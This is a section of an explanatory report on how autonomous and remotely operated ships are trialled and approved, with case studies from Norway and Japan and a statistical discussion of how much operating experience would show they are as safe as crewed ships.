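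The trial takes place in a fixed test area or inside a safety zone that moves with the ship. Authorities can use traffic density maps to find areas with little traffic, then warn other vessels with notices to mariners, radio messages or buoys. For the first tests of collision avoidance, the Commission recommends an area that nobody else is using.

One person is responsible for the whole trial and decides whether conditions allow it to start. A contact point, reachable by the authority at any time, has the power to abort it. The authority should never take command of the ship, but it can demand an immediate stop. If people control the ship remotely, a support vessel must be available in case they lose control completely.

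### Staging an encounter

Suppose testers want to know whether the 90-metre container ship from the earlier examples gives way to a coaster approaching from starboard. They hire a workboat to play the coaster. Both vessels travel at 12 knots, at right angles, towards the same point. The safety crew needs one minute to take over and the ship needs four minutes to stop, so the testers decide to abort five minutes before the vessels would meet.

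This abort point is safe, but the safety crew would interrupt some runs that would pass under the formal rule Müller and colleagues used for crossings. That rule allows the software to complete its first turn as late as four and three-quarter minutes before the ships meet.

The testers could instead have the workboat run half a mile behind its collision track. If neither vessel manoeuvred, they would pass about 0.35 nautical miles (650 metres) apart. The software should still give way, because Müller and colleagues' rule calls for 1,800 metres, but a failure to act no longer causes a collision. The crew can then wait longer before stepping in. (The figures for the crew and the workboat are invented.)

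The Commission expects applicants to be able to record video, radar, AIS and radio traffic. Their final report should explain how the trial met its objectives. Reporting the time and distance sailed and the circumstances in which people had to intervene is optional, but an authority that wants to use the trial as evidence should require it. Other interested parties can see the relevant parts of the report only if the applicant consents, which may help to explain why owners publish so little about the ships described below.

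Authorities can also give developers recordings of traffic in the test area to help them prepare their software. This makes the trial safer, but good results there are then weaker evidence that the software will perform well in waters the developers have not studied.

### Why trials favour calm days and cooperative traffic

Most of these precautions make the trial easier than normal service. Authorities guide early trials towards quiet water and can rule out trials in the worst season. The person in charge can postpone a run when the forecast is poor, and has good reason to, since an accident could end the whole project. Waiting for a particular kind of bad weather also costs money, because the hired boats and crews are idle until it comes.

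Traffic is also easier to handle in a trial. Warnings keep some vessels away, and the workboat's skipper knows the plan and has a radio. In ordinary traffic, a fishing crew hauling nets might turn without warning, or radio the ship to ask what it is going to do. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) points out that most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet evaluate sound signals or radio calls. A staged encounter is unlikely to reveal this limitation, because the skipper has no reason to call.

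Leaving out aborted runs can make the results look even better. Suppose testers plan 60 encounters, cancel 12 because of high waves, and take over in six of the rest. If the ship handles the other 42 well, the owner could report a perfect score by counting only those. Counting the six interventions as failures lowers the score to 42 out of 48, or 88%, and the 12 cancelled runs provide no evidence. An approver should ask for the outcome of every planned run, including those that were cancelled.

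Trials should start in easy conditions, because a ship that fails on a calm day should not go out in a storm. A problem arises if the final approval covers rougher weather or heavier traffic than the trial did. One way to narrow the gap is to run the software in the background on ordinary voyages. An officer navigates as usual, in whatever weather comes, while the software records what it would have done. Once the officer turns, the encounter no longer follows from the software's own choices, so its later decisions are hard to judge. But the recording still shows whether the software detected the other vessel in time.

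### Reach Remote 1: from support vessel to sailing alone

Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre Norwegian vessel that surveys and inspects the seabed for energy companies, has permission to work with nobody on board. Its designer, Kongsberg Maritime, says DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority oversaw its sea trials before delivery. Reach Remote 1 started commercial work in April 2025 with a support vessel close by, so that people could watch it directly while operators ashore controlled it.

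In October 2025 the authority granted a permit to operate without the support vessel, with technical validation from DNV. The owner's announcement, Reach Subsea's *Reach Remote 1* (2025), describes the permit as the start of the final phase towards full certification. Two days earlier, the vessel had left alone for the Ormen Lange gas field to work for Shell. Reach Subsea's Bjørg Mathisen Døving told Kongsberg Maritime that the authority had first demanded extensive reporting and risk assessments.

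This sequence is sensible because the owner removed one safeguard only after working with it for six months. Reach Subsea's chief operating officer, Inge Grutle, says the company's people proved that safety and situational awareness are at least as good as on crewed vessels, and that DNV and the authority validated this through the permit. But the announcement does not give the hours sailed, the sea states, the number of encounters or how often anyone on the support vessel had to step in, so it is hard to judge how demanding those months were.

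The permit is also for remote operation. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency calls the vessel "fully autonomous", but Reach Subsea says it is operated entirely remotely. The evidence therefore concerns the operators, their displays and the data link at least as much as any collision-avoidance software. Running a similar vessel without continuous supervision would require further tests.

In service, the vessel occasionally had connection problems because seagulls nested on its satellite antennas. Døving describes this as the kind of problem a company discovers only through real-world experience. Engineers probably would not have foreseen the nesting, but they could have tested the effect of a cut or weakened link in advance with a hardware-in-the-loop test.

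Similar antennas on the same vessel are also not independent safeguards, because the birds, ice or salt that block one may block the others. Kongsberg Maritime presents the disruptions as minor and reports no loss of control.

### Four approved ships in Japan

Japan has approved larger ships. The Nippon Foundation, a private grant-making body, finances MEGURI2040, which aims for half of the country's coastal ships to navigate autonomously by 2040. By March 2026, all four of the programme's current ships had passed a government inspection as autonomous vessels. The dates and routes come mainly from The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026).

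| Ship | Type and gross tonnage | Route | Passed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olympia Dream Seto* | Passenger ferry, 942 | Shin-Okayama to the island of Shodoshima | December 2025 |
| *Genbu* | New container ship, 5,689 | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | 28 January 2026 |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Roll-on/roll-off cargo ship, 11,413 | Kushiro to Hitachi, about 1,600 km for the round trip | 9 February 2026 |
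| *Mikage* | Container ship, 749 | Kobe to Nagoya | 25 March 2026 |

The transport ministry set up an advisory committee on safety standards and inspection methods in June 2024, and the committee's findings were published a year later. Inspections include tests of the sensors, the software that plans avoidance manoeuvres, and other components that take over the crew's tasks. ClassNK, which also assessed ships in the programme, certified *Genbu* on 26 January. The ministry certified the ship on 28 January, and it entered service on 30 January. The ministry must therefore have done most of its work in advance or relied heavily on ClassNK.

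According to The Maritime Executive, ClassNK developed guidelines for autonomous operation based on the demonstration. This is reasonable when nobody has much experience, but it means the first ships helped shape the standard.

The Nippon Foundation describes the approved technology as equivalent to Level 4, a term from self-driving cars that means full automation in a designated area, under certain conditions, without human intervention. The approvals seem to let software navigate while people remain on board, which is a major step but a different one from Reach Remote 1's. The foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) calls the operations "crewless", but a photograph in its *Autonomous Seas* (2026) shows a crew member watching the screens on *Genbu*'s bridge at night, and the caption refers to "reduced crew requirements". The president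 of the Japanese seamen's union also expects the technology to reduce crews' workloads.

An earlier stage of the programme tested six ships between January and March 2022. It exposed difficulties with heavy traffic, automatic berthing and monitoring several ships from land, which the second stage was designed to address. Reporting these difficulties makes the trials more convincing.

The published evidence for the second stage is thin. *Hokuren Maru No. 2* completed a series of demonstration voyages on a route with many fishing boats and possible fog, but this does not show what conditions the ship met. If the weather was always clear, the voyages would provide no evidence about fog. The foundation's March announcement gives no hours, encounters, sea states or interventions for any of the four ships. The ministry plans to analyse data from the ships as it prepares for full commercial use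 around 2030. Publishing those figures could greatly increase the programme's value.

### Cargo ships that kept their crews

Two Norwegian cargo ships show how long it can take to go from a working ship to an uncrewed one. The fertiliser company Yara ordered the electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* in 2017. Kongsberg, which supplied the ship's technology, planned to test it for two years and then have it certified as an autonomous ship. The journalist Aasen reports that the ship has carried containers from Yara's factory in Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik since April 2022, at first three days a week.

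Almost 18 months after entering service, the *Yara Birkeland* still had a crew. At three days a week, it would have sailed on more than 200 days by that point. Its project manager, Jostein Braate, hoped to make it autonomous within another two years, according to Maritime Danmark's *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning*. Regular service on a fixed route had evidently not been enough to remove the crew, but it is unclear from the delay alone whether the obstacle was the software, the berthing equipment or the paperwork.

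The electric cargo ship *Marit* was built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew. Krogness reports in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that in July 2026 the ship was still awaiting final approval and carried two people who could take control if necessary. The owner could make these crossings better evidence for sailing without a crew by logging each time the two people touched the controls and what would probably have happened otherwise.

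A first voyage is weaker evidence than either of these services, because it shows only that software can handle each phase once, in that day's conditions. The Maritime Executive credits the Chinese ship *Zhi Fei* with the first fully autonomous end-to-end container voyage.

University ferries are useful for repeating tests. NTNU's *milliAmpere2* is a full-scale passenger ferry. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* describes how researchers have used it and its smaller predecessor to test sensor fusion, collision avoidance and docking in a real harbour. A harbour has many small boats but usually little of the wave motion that coastal ships face.

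### Taking an approval into another country's waters

Reach Subsea's two vessels have now gone through three national systems, which makes it possible to compare them with each other and with Japan's.

| Country | Decision | Technical review | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Permit from the Norwegian Maritime Authority | DNV | Remote operation of Reach Remote 1 without a support vessel |
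| United Kingdom | Acceptance of Norway's certification, with a letter of approval | DNV, for Norway's certification | Reach Remote 1 in UK waters |
| Australia | Certificates of survey and operation from the Australian Maritime Safety Authority | DNV, which issued a certificate of class | Reach Remote 2, its remote operations centre and the company's procedures |
| Japan | Inspection by the transport ministry | ClassNK | Autonomous navigation on domestic routes |

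Britain approved the vessel quickly because its requirements were already close to those Norway had applied. According to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026), Norway had certified the vessel under the IMO's guidelines on alternatives and equivalents, which are close to the agency's own guidance. The agency could therefore accept DNV's surveys without repeating them. Reach Subsea reports that the agency also reviewed the concept, the risk management and the verification of remote operations, and found them at least as safe as IMO instruments require.

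Reach Remote 2 instead joined the Australian register, and the Australian authority issued its own certificates, according to Offshore Energy's *Reach Subsea cleared to operate in Australian waters*. The vessel has since completed a 26-day remote operation offshore. A cargo line, AAL Shipping, carried it from Norway, so its owner probably did not have to ask every country along the way for permission. Neither approval therefore shows that an uncrewed ship could easily make a long international voyage.

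Authorities in Norway, Australia and the UK have each found Reach Subsea's case acceptable, and the company presents these approvals as proof that its operations can meet regulators' expectations in several countries. DNV did much of the technical work each time, so the approvals are not three independent tests of the case. If DNV had overlooked a hazard, all three authorities could easily have missed it.

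The North Sea countries are trying to make such approvals easier. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) committed the UK, Belgian, Danish and Dutch authorities to early contact about cross-border operations and regular meetings to share what they learn. Norway joined in May 2024, according to *Navigating innovative currents* by Belgium's FPS Mobility, and Kongsberg Maritime also lists France and Germany as signatories. The memorandum is not legally binding. Each country can still refuse a project, and the text acknowledges that requirements differ between their coastal waters.

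The MASS Code also allows for such differences. When IMO adopted it, the organization urged governments to facilitate the operation of ships that comply, "together with any additional measures necessary" for safety in their own jurisdictions. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) announces no US permit for ships that follow the Code, so an owner should not treat compliance as permission to enter US waters without a crew.

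A second authority has good safety reasons to review an approval granted elsewhere. An operational envelope that suits gas fields far offshore may not suit a strait full of small fishing boats, and a data link that is reliable in one country may be patchy in another. A coastal state also has to organise any rescue. But repeating every test would add cost without much new evidence. The second authority could accept the existing tests of steering, machinery and fault handling, and ask for new ones only for conditions that differ in its waters, such as traffic, currents and radio coverage.

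### A bridge left unmanned in mid-ocean

Large ocean-going ships may start with a more limited step. In June 2026, ABS, the South Korean companies Polaris Shipping and HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, and the navigation developer Avikus agreed to study a "conditional unmanned bridge" for one of Polaris's very large ore carriers. The crew would stay on board, but the bridge could be empty in defined low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage.

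According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), Polaris will use data from real operations to work out where the boundary between people and software should be and how quickly crews respond. Avikus will define the navigation system and its requirements, the shipyard will identify design changes, and ABS will review safety and compare the concept with existing rules. The project will produce a technical publication, not an approval, and ABS will be reviewing a concept it is also helping to develop.

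Leaving the bridge unattended in mid-ocean has clear advantages over sailing without a crew, because people on board can repair machinery, fight a fire and eventually take over the bridge. Ships also meet less traffic there, so the software has fewer chances to make a mistake. The main difficulty is that an officer elsewhere on the ship needs time to return and understand the situation.

Suppose the ore carrier travels at 14 knots and needs ten minutes to get clear of another vessel once an officer has decided what to do. If the officer first needs five minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation, like some captains in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, the system has to raise the alarm at least 15 minutes ahead. For a ship approaching head-on at the same speed, this means a distance of 7 nautical miles, which should usually be achievable with radar and AIS. For a fishing boat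 that is not moving, it means 3.5 miles. (The ship's speed and manoeuvring time are invented.)

The fishing boat is the harder case, even though the required distance is shorter, because the ship may detect it late. An empty radar screen is therefore not enough to make conditions "low-risk". The study should also limit the sea state to one in which the radar can still detect a small boat at the required distance, and an officer should return to the bridge before the weather exceeds that limit. If some officers need ten minutes instead of five, the required distance for the fishing boat rises to 4.7 miles, and the bridge could be empty on fewer days.

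## How much operating experience would show equal safety

The approvals granted so far are based on documents, tests and short periods of service. A more direct way to check whether autonomous ships meet the MASS Code's benchmark, the safety "expected of a conventional ship", would be to compare their accident rate with that of conventional ships. That requires a reliable rate for conventional ships and a great deal of sailing by autonomous ones.

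### Accident rates of conventional ships

*Quantification of the risk reduction potential of autonomous navigation* (de Vos, Pruyn and Hekkenberg, 2022) counts 7,329 serious collisions, contacts and strandings of cargo ships between 2000 and 2018, or 386 a year. "Serious" means that the ship suffered significant damage or had to leave service. On average, these accidents caused the total loss of 35 ships and killed 42 people a year. The study estimates their cost at €2.03 billion a year, or €62,000 per ship, which implies a fleet of about 33,000. The rates are therefore about 0.012 serious navigation accidents and 0.0011 total losses per ship-year (one ship in service for one year).

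Other sources give loss rates of the same order. According to the data company IHS Markit, total losses from all causes fell from 0.16% of the world fleet in 2015 to 0.09% in 2019. *At least as safe as manned shipping?* (Porathe, Hoem and colleagues, 2018) cites 33 losses in 2016 and about 33,000 merchant ships, or 0.1%, although the two counts use different size limits. Bulk carriers seem to be lost less often. INTERCARGO's *Bulk Carrier Casualty Report 2025* lists nine losses by grounding in ten years, 45% of the total, which implies 20 losses in all. Assuming that about 12,000 bulk carriers were in service, that is roughly 0.00017 per ship-year, or 0.017%.

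Under-reporting makes conventional ships look safer than they are. IALA, the international organisation for marine aids to navigation, warns that owners, authorities and ports do not always want to publish accidents, and that records of non-serious ones are especially incomplete. Some serious accidents go unreported too. The fleet has about as many cargo ships of 40 to 80 metres as of 80 to 120 metres, but de Vos and colleagues found only about half as many reported accidents among the smaller ones. An autonomous ship that logs and reports everything will look worse than it should when compared with such records.

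The comparison group also matters. *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea* (de Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda, 2021), an earlier study of the same database and period, puts navigation-related losses of cargo ships at 19 a year instead of 35. It excludes ships built before 1980, which may explain much of the difference. Narrowing the group makes the comparison fairer but the accident rate less certain. The largest class of tankers in the 2022 study had only two ships and one accident, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.0007 to 0.15 per ship-year.

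Accident rates also change over time. Eliopoulou and colleagues found that serious accidents on passenger ships became considerably less frequent in the decade to 2021. But Britain's chief inspector of marine accidents sees no such improvement in significant collisions and groundings of merchant vessels, according to Shipping Australia's *Shipping needs to radically re-think role of watchkeepers, says MAIB* (2025).

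### The rule of three

Suppose that accidents happen independently at a constant rate of r per ship-year. The probability of having none in n ship-years is then e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn equals ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n ship-years without an accident, the owner can therefore be 95% confident that

r < 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If conventional ships have, for illustration, 0.005 collisions per ship-year, the owner of autonomous ships needs 3/0.005 = 600 ship-years without a collision to show that they do no worse. Ten ships would take 60 years to reach that total. If one collision happens, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the requirement rises to about 950 ship-years.

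The table repeats the calculation with the rates above.

| Benchmark | Rate per ship-year | Ship-years needed with no event | With one event | Time for ten ships with no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision (illustrative) | 0.005 | 600 | 950 | 60 years |
| Serious navigation accident, cargo ships | 0.012 | 260 | 410 | 26 years |
| Total loss in such an accident, cargo ships | 0.0011 | 2,800 | 4,500 | 280 years |
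| Total loss from any cause, world fleet in 2015 | 0.0016 | 1,900 | 3,000 | 190 years |
| Total loss from any cause, world fleet in 2019 | 0.0009 | 3,300 | 5,300 | 330 years |
| Total loss from any cause, bulk carriers | 0.00017 | 18,000 | 28,000 | 1,800 years |

An owner could need less operating time by counting all serious navigation accidents, since these are the most common events in the table. But 260 ship-years without one would provide little evidence about the rate of total losses, which are about ten times rarer. Using the count of 19 losses a year instead of 35 would raise the requirement in the third row from 2,800 to about 5,200 ship-years if the fleet were the same size.

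The test is also much harder to pass than "equal safety" suggests, and a fleet that fails it may still be safer than conventional ships. At the illustrative collision rate, ships exactly as safe as conventional ones have only a 5% chance of sailing 600 ship-years without a collision. Ships with half that rate have only a 22% chance. To give these safer ships an 80% chance of passing, the owner would need a test of about 3,900 ship-years that allows up to 12 collisions.

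Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that they would need 275 million miles of driving to show with 95% confidence that their cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, who cause about one per 100 million miles. Developers can at least accumulate miles quickly by running thousands of identical cars.

### Counting near misses

Near misses are more common than collisions, so a comparison based on them needs less time. If conventional ships have 100 near misses for every collision, the illustrative rate becomes 0.5 near misses per ship-year, and ten ships would have about five a year.

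Near misses can stand in for collisions only if they turn into collisions equally often on both kinds of ship. Suppose autonomous ships have half as many near misses, but one in 20 ends in a collision instead of one in 100, because nobody on board makes a last-minute turn. Their collision rate is then 0.0125 per ship-year, two and a half times the conventional rate. Some near misses may also go unrecorded, for example when the ship fails to detect a kayak.

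Owners' reports are a poor source for the conventional rate because they leave out minor events most often. For vessels that carry AIS, AIS records are better. The studies of American coastal waters and the Singapore Strait described earlier used such records to find or construct close encounters for testing. Researchers could use the same kind of data to measure how often crewed ships pass too close to each other, then apply the same distance limits to autonomous ships on the same routes.

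### Adding simulation results

With Bayesian statistics, an approver can combine simulation results with experience at sea. The approver first decides how many accident-free ship-years the simulations are worth, then adds the real ones. If the simulations are worth b ship-years and the ships sail n more without a collision, a simple version of the method gives

r < 3/(b + n)

with 95% probability. (The approver's initial belief about the rate is here an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/b.) If the simulations are worth 400 ship-years, the fleet needs 200 more at sea instead of 600. If they are worth only 100, it needs 500. If they are worth 600, it needs none, so the choice of b can decide the result before any ship has sailed.

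A developer can simulate a million ship-years in a few weeks, but these should not count as a million real ones. If the simulator omits a wave force or radar clutter, every run has the same error, and more runs do not correct it. The approver should set b, the credit given to simulated experience, low for conditions in which nobody has checked the simulator against a real ship, and publish the result for several values of b.

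Marine researchers also use Bayesian methods to estimate risk during a voyage. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) describes models built with Bayesian belief networks, which link causes and consequences by probabilities and can estimate the risk at any point in the operating area. These estimates can help a ship choose a safer route, but the probabilities in the network need evidence of their own, and a low estimate is not a substitute for an accident rate.

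### Testing officers in the same encounters

Testers could also put experienced officers and the software through the same simulated encounters. This would measure how well human navigators perform, a figure the Code's benchmark lacks. Suppose officers handle 2% of encounters badly and the software 1%. Testers would need to run each through about 2,300 encounters to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At 20 minutes per encounter, that is about 770 hours of officers' time, which is practical compared with 600 ship-years.

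The comparison assumes that officers behave in a simulator as they do at sea. They are probably more alert during a 20-minute test than at four in the morning, which makes the software look worse by comparison. A simulator has the opposite bias if it gives the software perfect tracks and the officers a poor picture of the sea.

The encounter studies described earlier mostly compare programs with other programs or with formal rules. The simulator experiment by Veitch and colleagues involved people, but it measured how well they supervised automated vessels. *Addressing the Accidental Risks of Maritime Transportation* (Hoem, Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2019) examines whether autonomous technology could have prevented past accidents on conventional ships. This can show where software might help, but it cannot show equal safety, because accident reports contain only encounters that people handled badly.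 A fair comparison would also include difficult encounters that officers handled well.

### Widening the limits gradually

An owner can start in light traffic and calm water with people close by, then remove safeguards and extend the operational envelope as experience grows. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) proposes a gradual approach to certification, and Reach Remote 1 followed such an approach, working with a support vessel for six months before sailing without it.

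Six months is half a ship-year, and even with no accidents it would only rule out rates above six accidents per year. The better argument for gradual release is that it limits damage while people learn. A small survey vessel far from other traffic can do little harm, and each stage may reveal faults such as the seagulls on the antennas.

Using gradual release to demonstrate safety assumes that success under one set of limits predicts success under the next. This is reasonable for the reliability of a steering pump but much less so for detecting small boats, because 100 ship-years in waves below 1.5 metres provide no direct evidence about radar clutter in waves of 2.5 metres. An approver should therefore count experience separately for each sea state and traffic density, and restrict the ship again if it has trouble after its limits are extended.

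### Why experience may not accumulate

All these calculations assume that the ship stays the same, but its software will change. As *Certified Control* points out for cars, a change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence collected before it. If ten ships receive an update every three months, each version runs for only 2.5 ship-years. If no accidents occur in that time, the evidence shows only that the accident rate is below 1.2 per ship-year, which is 240 times the illustrative benchmark.

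Some updates, such as a new chart display, have no effect on how the ship gives way, so discarding all earlier experience after every update would be excessive. A developer could replay recorded encounters through the old and new versions and list every case in which their decisions differ. Experience from encounters in which the decisions match could still count, while the cases that differ would need new tests.

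The Code requires neither approach. IMO's provisions on surveys and ConOps reviews after a software change cover remote operations centres as well as ships. IMO also expects testing and assurance throughout the software's life. None of these provisions specifies how much of the operating record from before a change still counts.

Fleets are also small and varied. A year each on an uncrewed survey vessel, a Japanese ferry with people on board and a container ship adds up to three ship-years, but combining them assumes that differences in hull size, software and human supervision hardly affect safety.

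Even the experience that could be combined is mostly held by separate companies. The Code's recording provisions are fairly thorough. Logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including remote operation and automated decisions, and the ship should protect them during an incident. SOLAS requirements for voyage data recorders, the ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box, also apply. The weak points are the 30-day minimum for storage and the limits on access. Owners should provide the data to the Administration and accident investigators on request, but the logging provisions name no other recipients. Annual surveys include a check of operational records, but an owner who stores only the minimum could show the surveyor only one month of the past twelve.

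Accident investigations are slow to fill this gap. A safety specialist at DNV GL (now DNV) said in 2019 that accident reports can take more than a year to reach the industry, according to IHS Markit. The experience-building phase is meant to address data formats and access, but DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) explains that the mandatory Code can go ahead before the phase is complete.

### Is equal safety the right target?

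Supporters of autonomous ships expect them to be safer than conventional ships because people make so many mistakes. One Sea's *Autonomous Ships and Safety at Sea* lists a reduced risk of human error among the potential benefits. According to IIMS's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025 report published by EMSA* (2025), EMSA's figures for 2015 to 2024 show that the human element played a part in 78.8% of investigated casualties and incidents. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* cites a narrower measure from EMSA, by which 54.2% involved at least one human action as an accident event.

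Some of these accidents look easy for software to prevent. Porathe and colleagues describe the 2015 collision off Scotland between the cargo ship *Daroja* and the oil barge *Erin Wood*. The vessels approached each other for almost two hours on a clear summer afternoon, with radar and AIS available on both bridges, but neither officer noticed in time. A simple alarm might have prevented the collision.

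But neither percentage measures how many accidents automation would prevent. As de Vos and colleagues explain, crews usually don't report the system failures they fix, while a failure they cannot fix may be recorded as human error. In a presentation, Hoem (2019) distinguishes between accidents that automation would prevent, new ones it would cause and those that crews prevent today. Suppose the statistics show 100 accidents on conventional ships but leave out another 50 that crews prevented. If automation prevents 60 of the 100, causes 20 new ones and lets 30 of the 50 happen, the total is 90. If it still prevents 60 but causes 25 new ones and lets 45 of the 50 happen, the total is 110.

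Porathe and colleagues imagine one of the new accidents in a narrow Norwegian strait, where the sun blinds an autonomous ship's cameras, a bridge hides an overturned kayak from its radar, and the remote operator is having a coffee. They also expect problems when control passes between software and people. *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that captains and mates in a Norwegian study worry about losing their skills and depending too much on the technology. If they are right, people may become worse at catching the software's mistakes as it takes over more of their work.

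People also disagree about what to count. de Vos and colleagues estimate that removing the crews from all cargo ships would save 121 lives a year even if the ships had just as many accidents. Keeping the crews but preventing every navigation accident would save only 27. An uncrewed ship could therefore count as safer by total deaths despite having more collisions, which would put people on other vessels, such as small sailing boats, at greater risk.

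A stricter target would require autonomous ships to be at least as safe as the most advanced crewed ships, which the 2021 study treats as an important condition for public acceptance. This would prevent an owner from choosing old, badly run ships for comparison, but it would also lower the benchmark rate, so the evidence would take longer to gather. If autonomous ships are safer, a long delay would also lead to deaths they could have prevented.

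de Vos, Hekkenberg and Koelman (2020) suggest that designers could use the lower risk to life on uncrewed ships to justify less strict design requirements while keeping safety equivalent. This makes sense for lifeboats and cabins. It is harder to justify for the parts of the hull that keep a damaged ship afloat, because a ship that sinks with nobody on board can still spill its fuel and block a channel.
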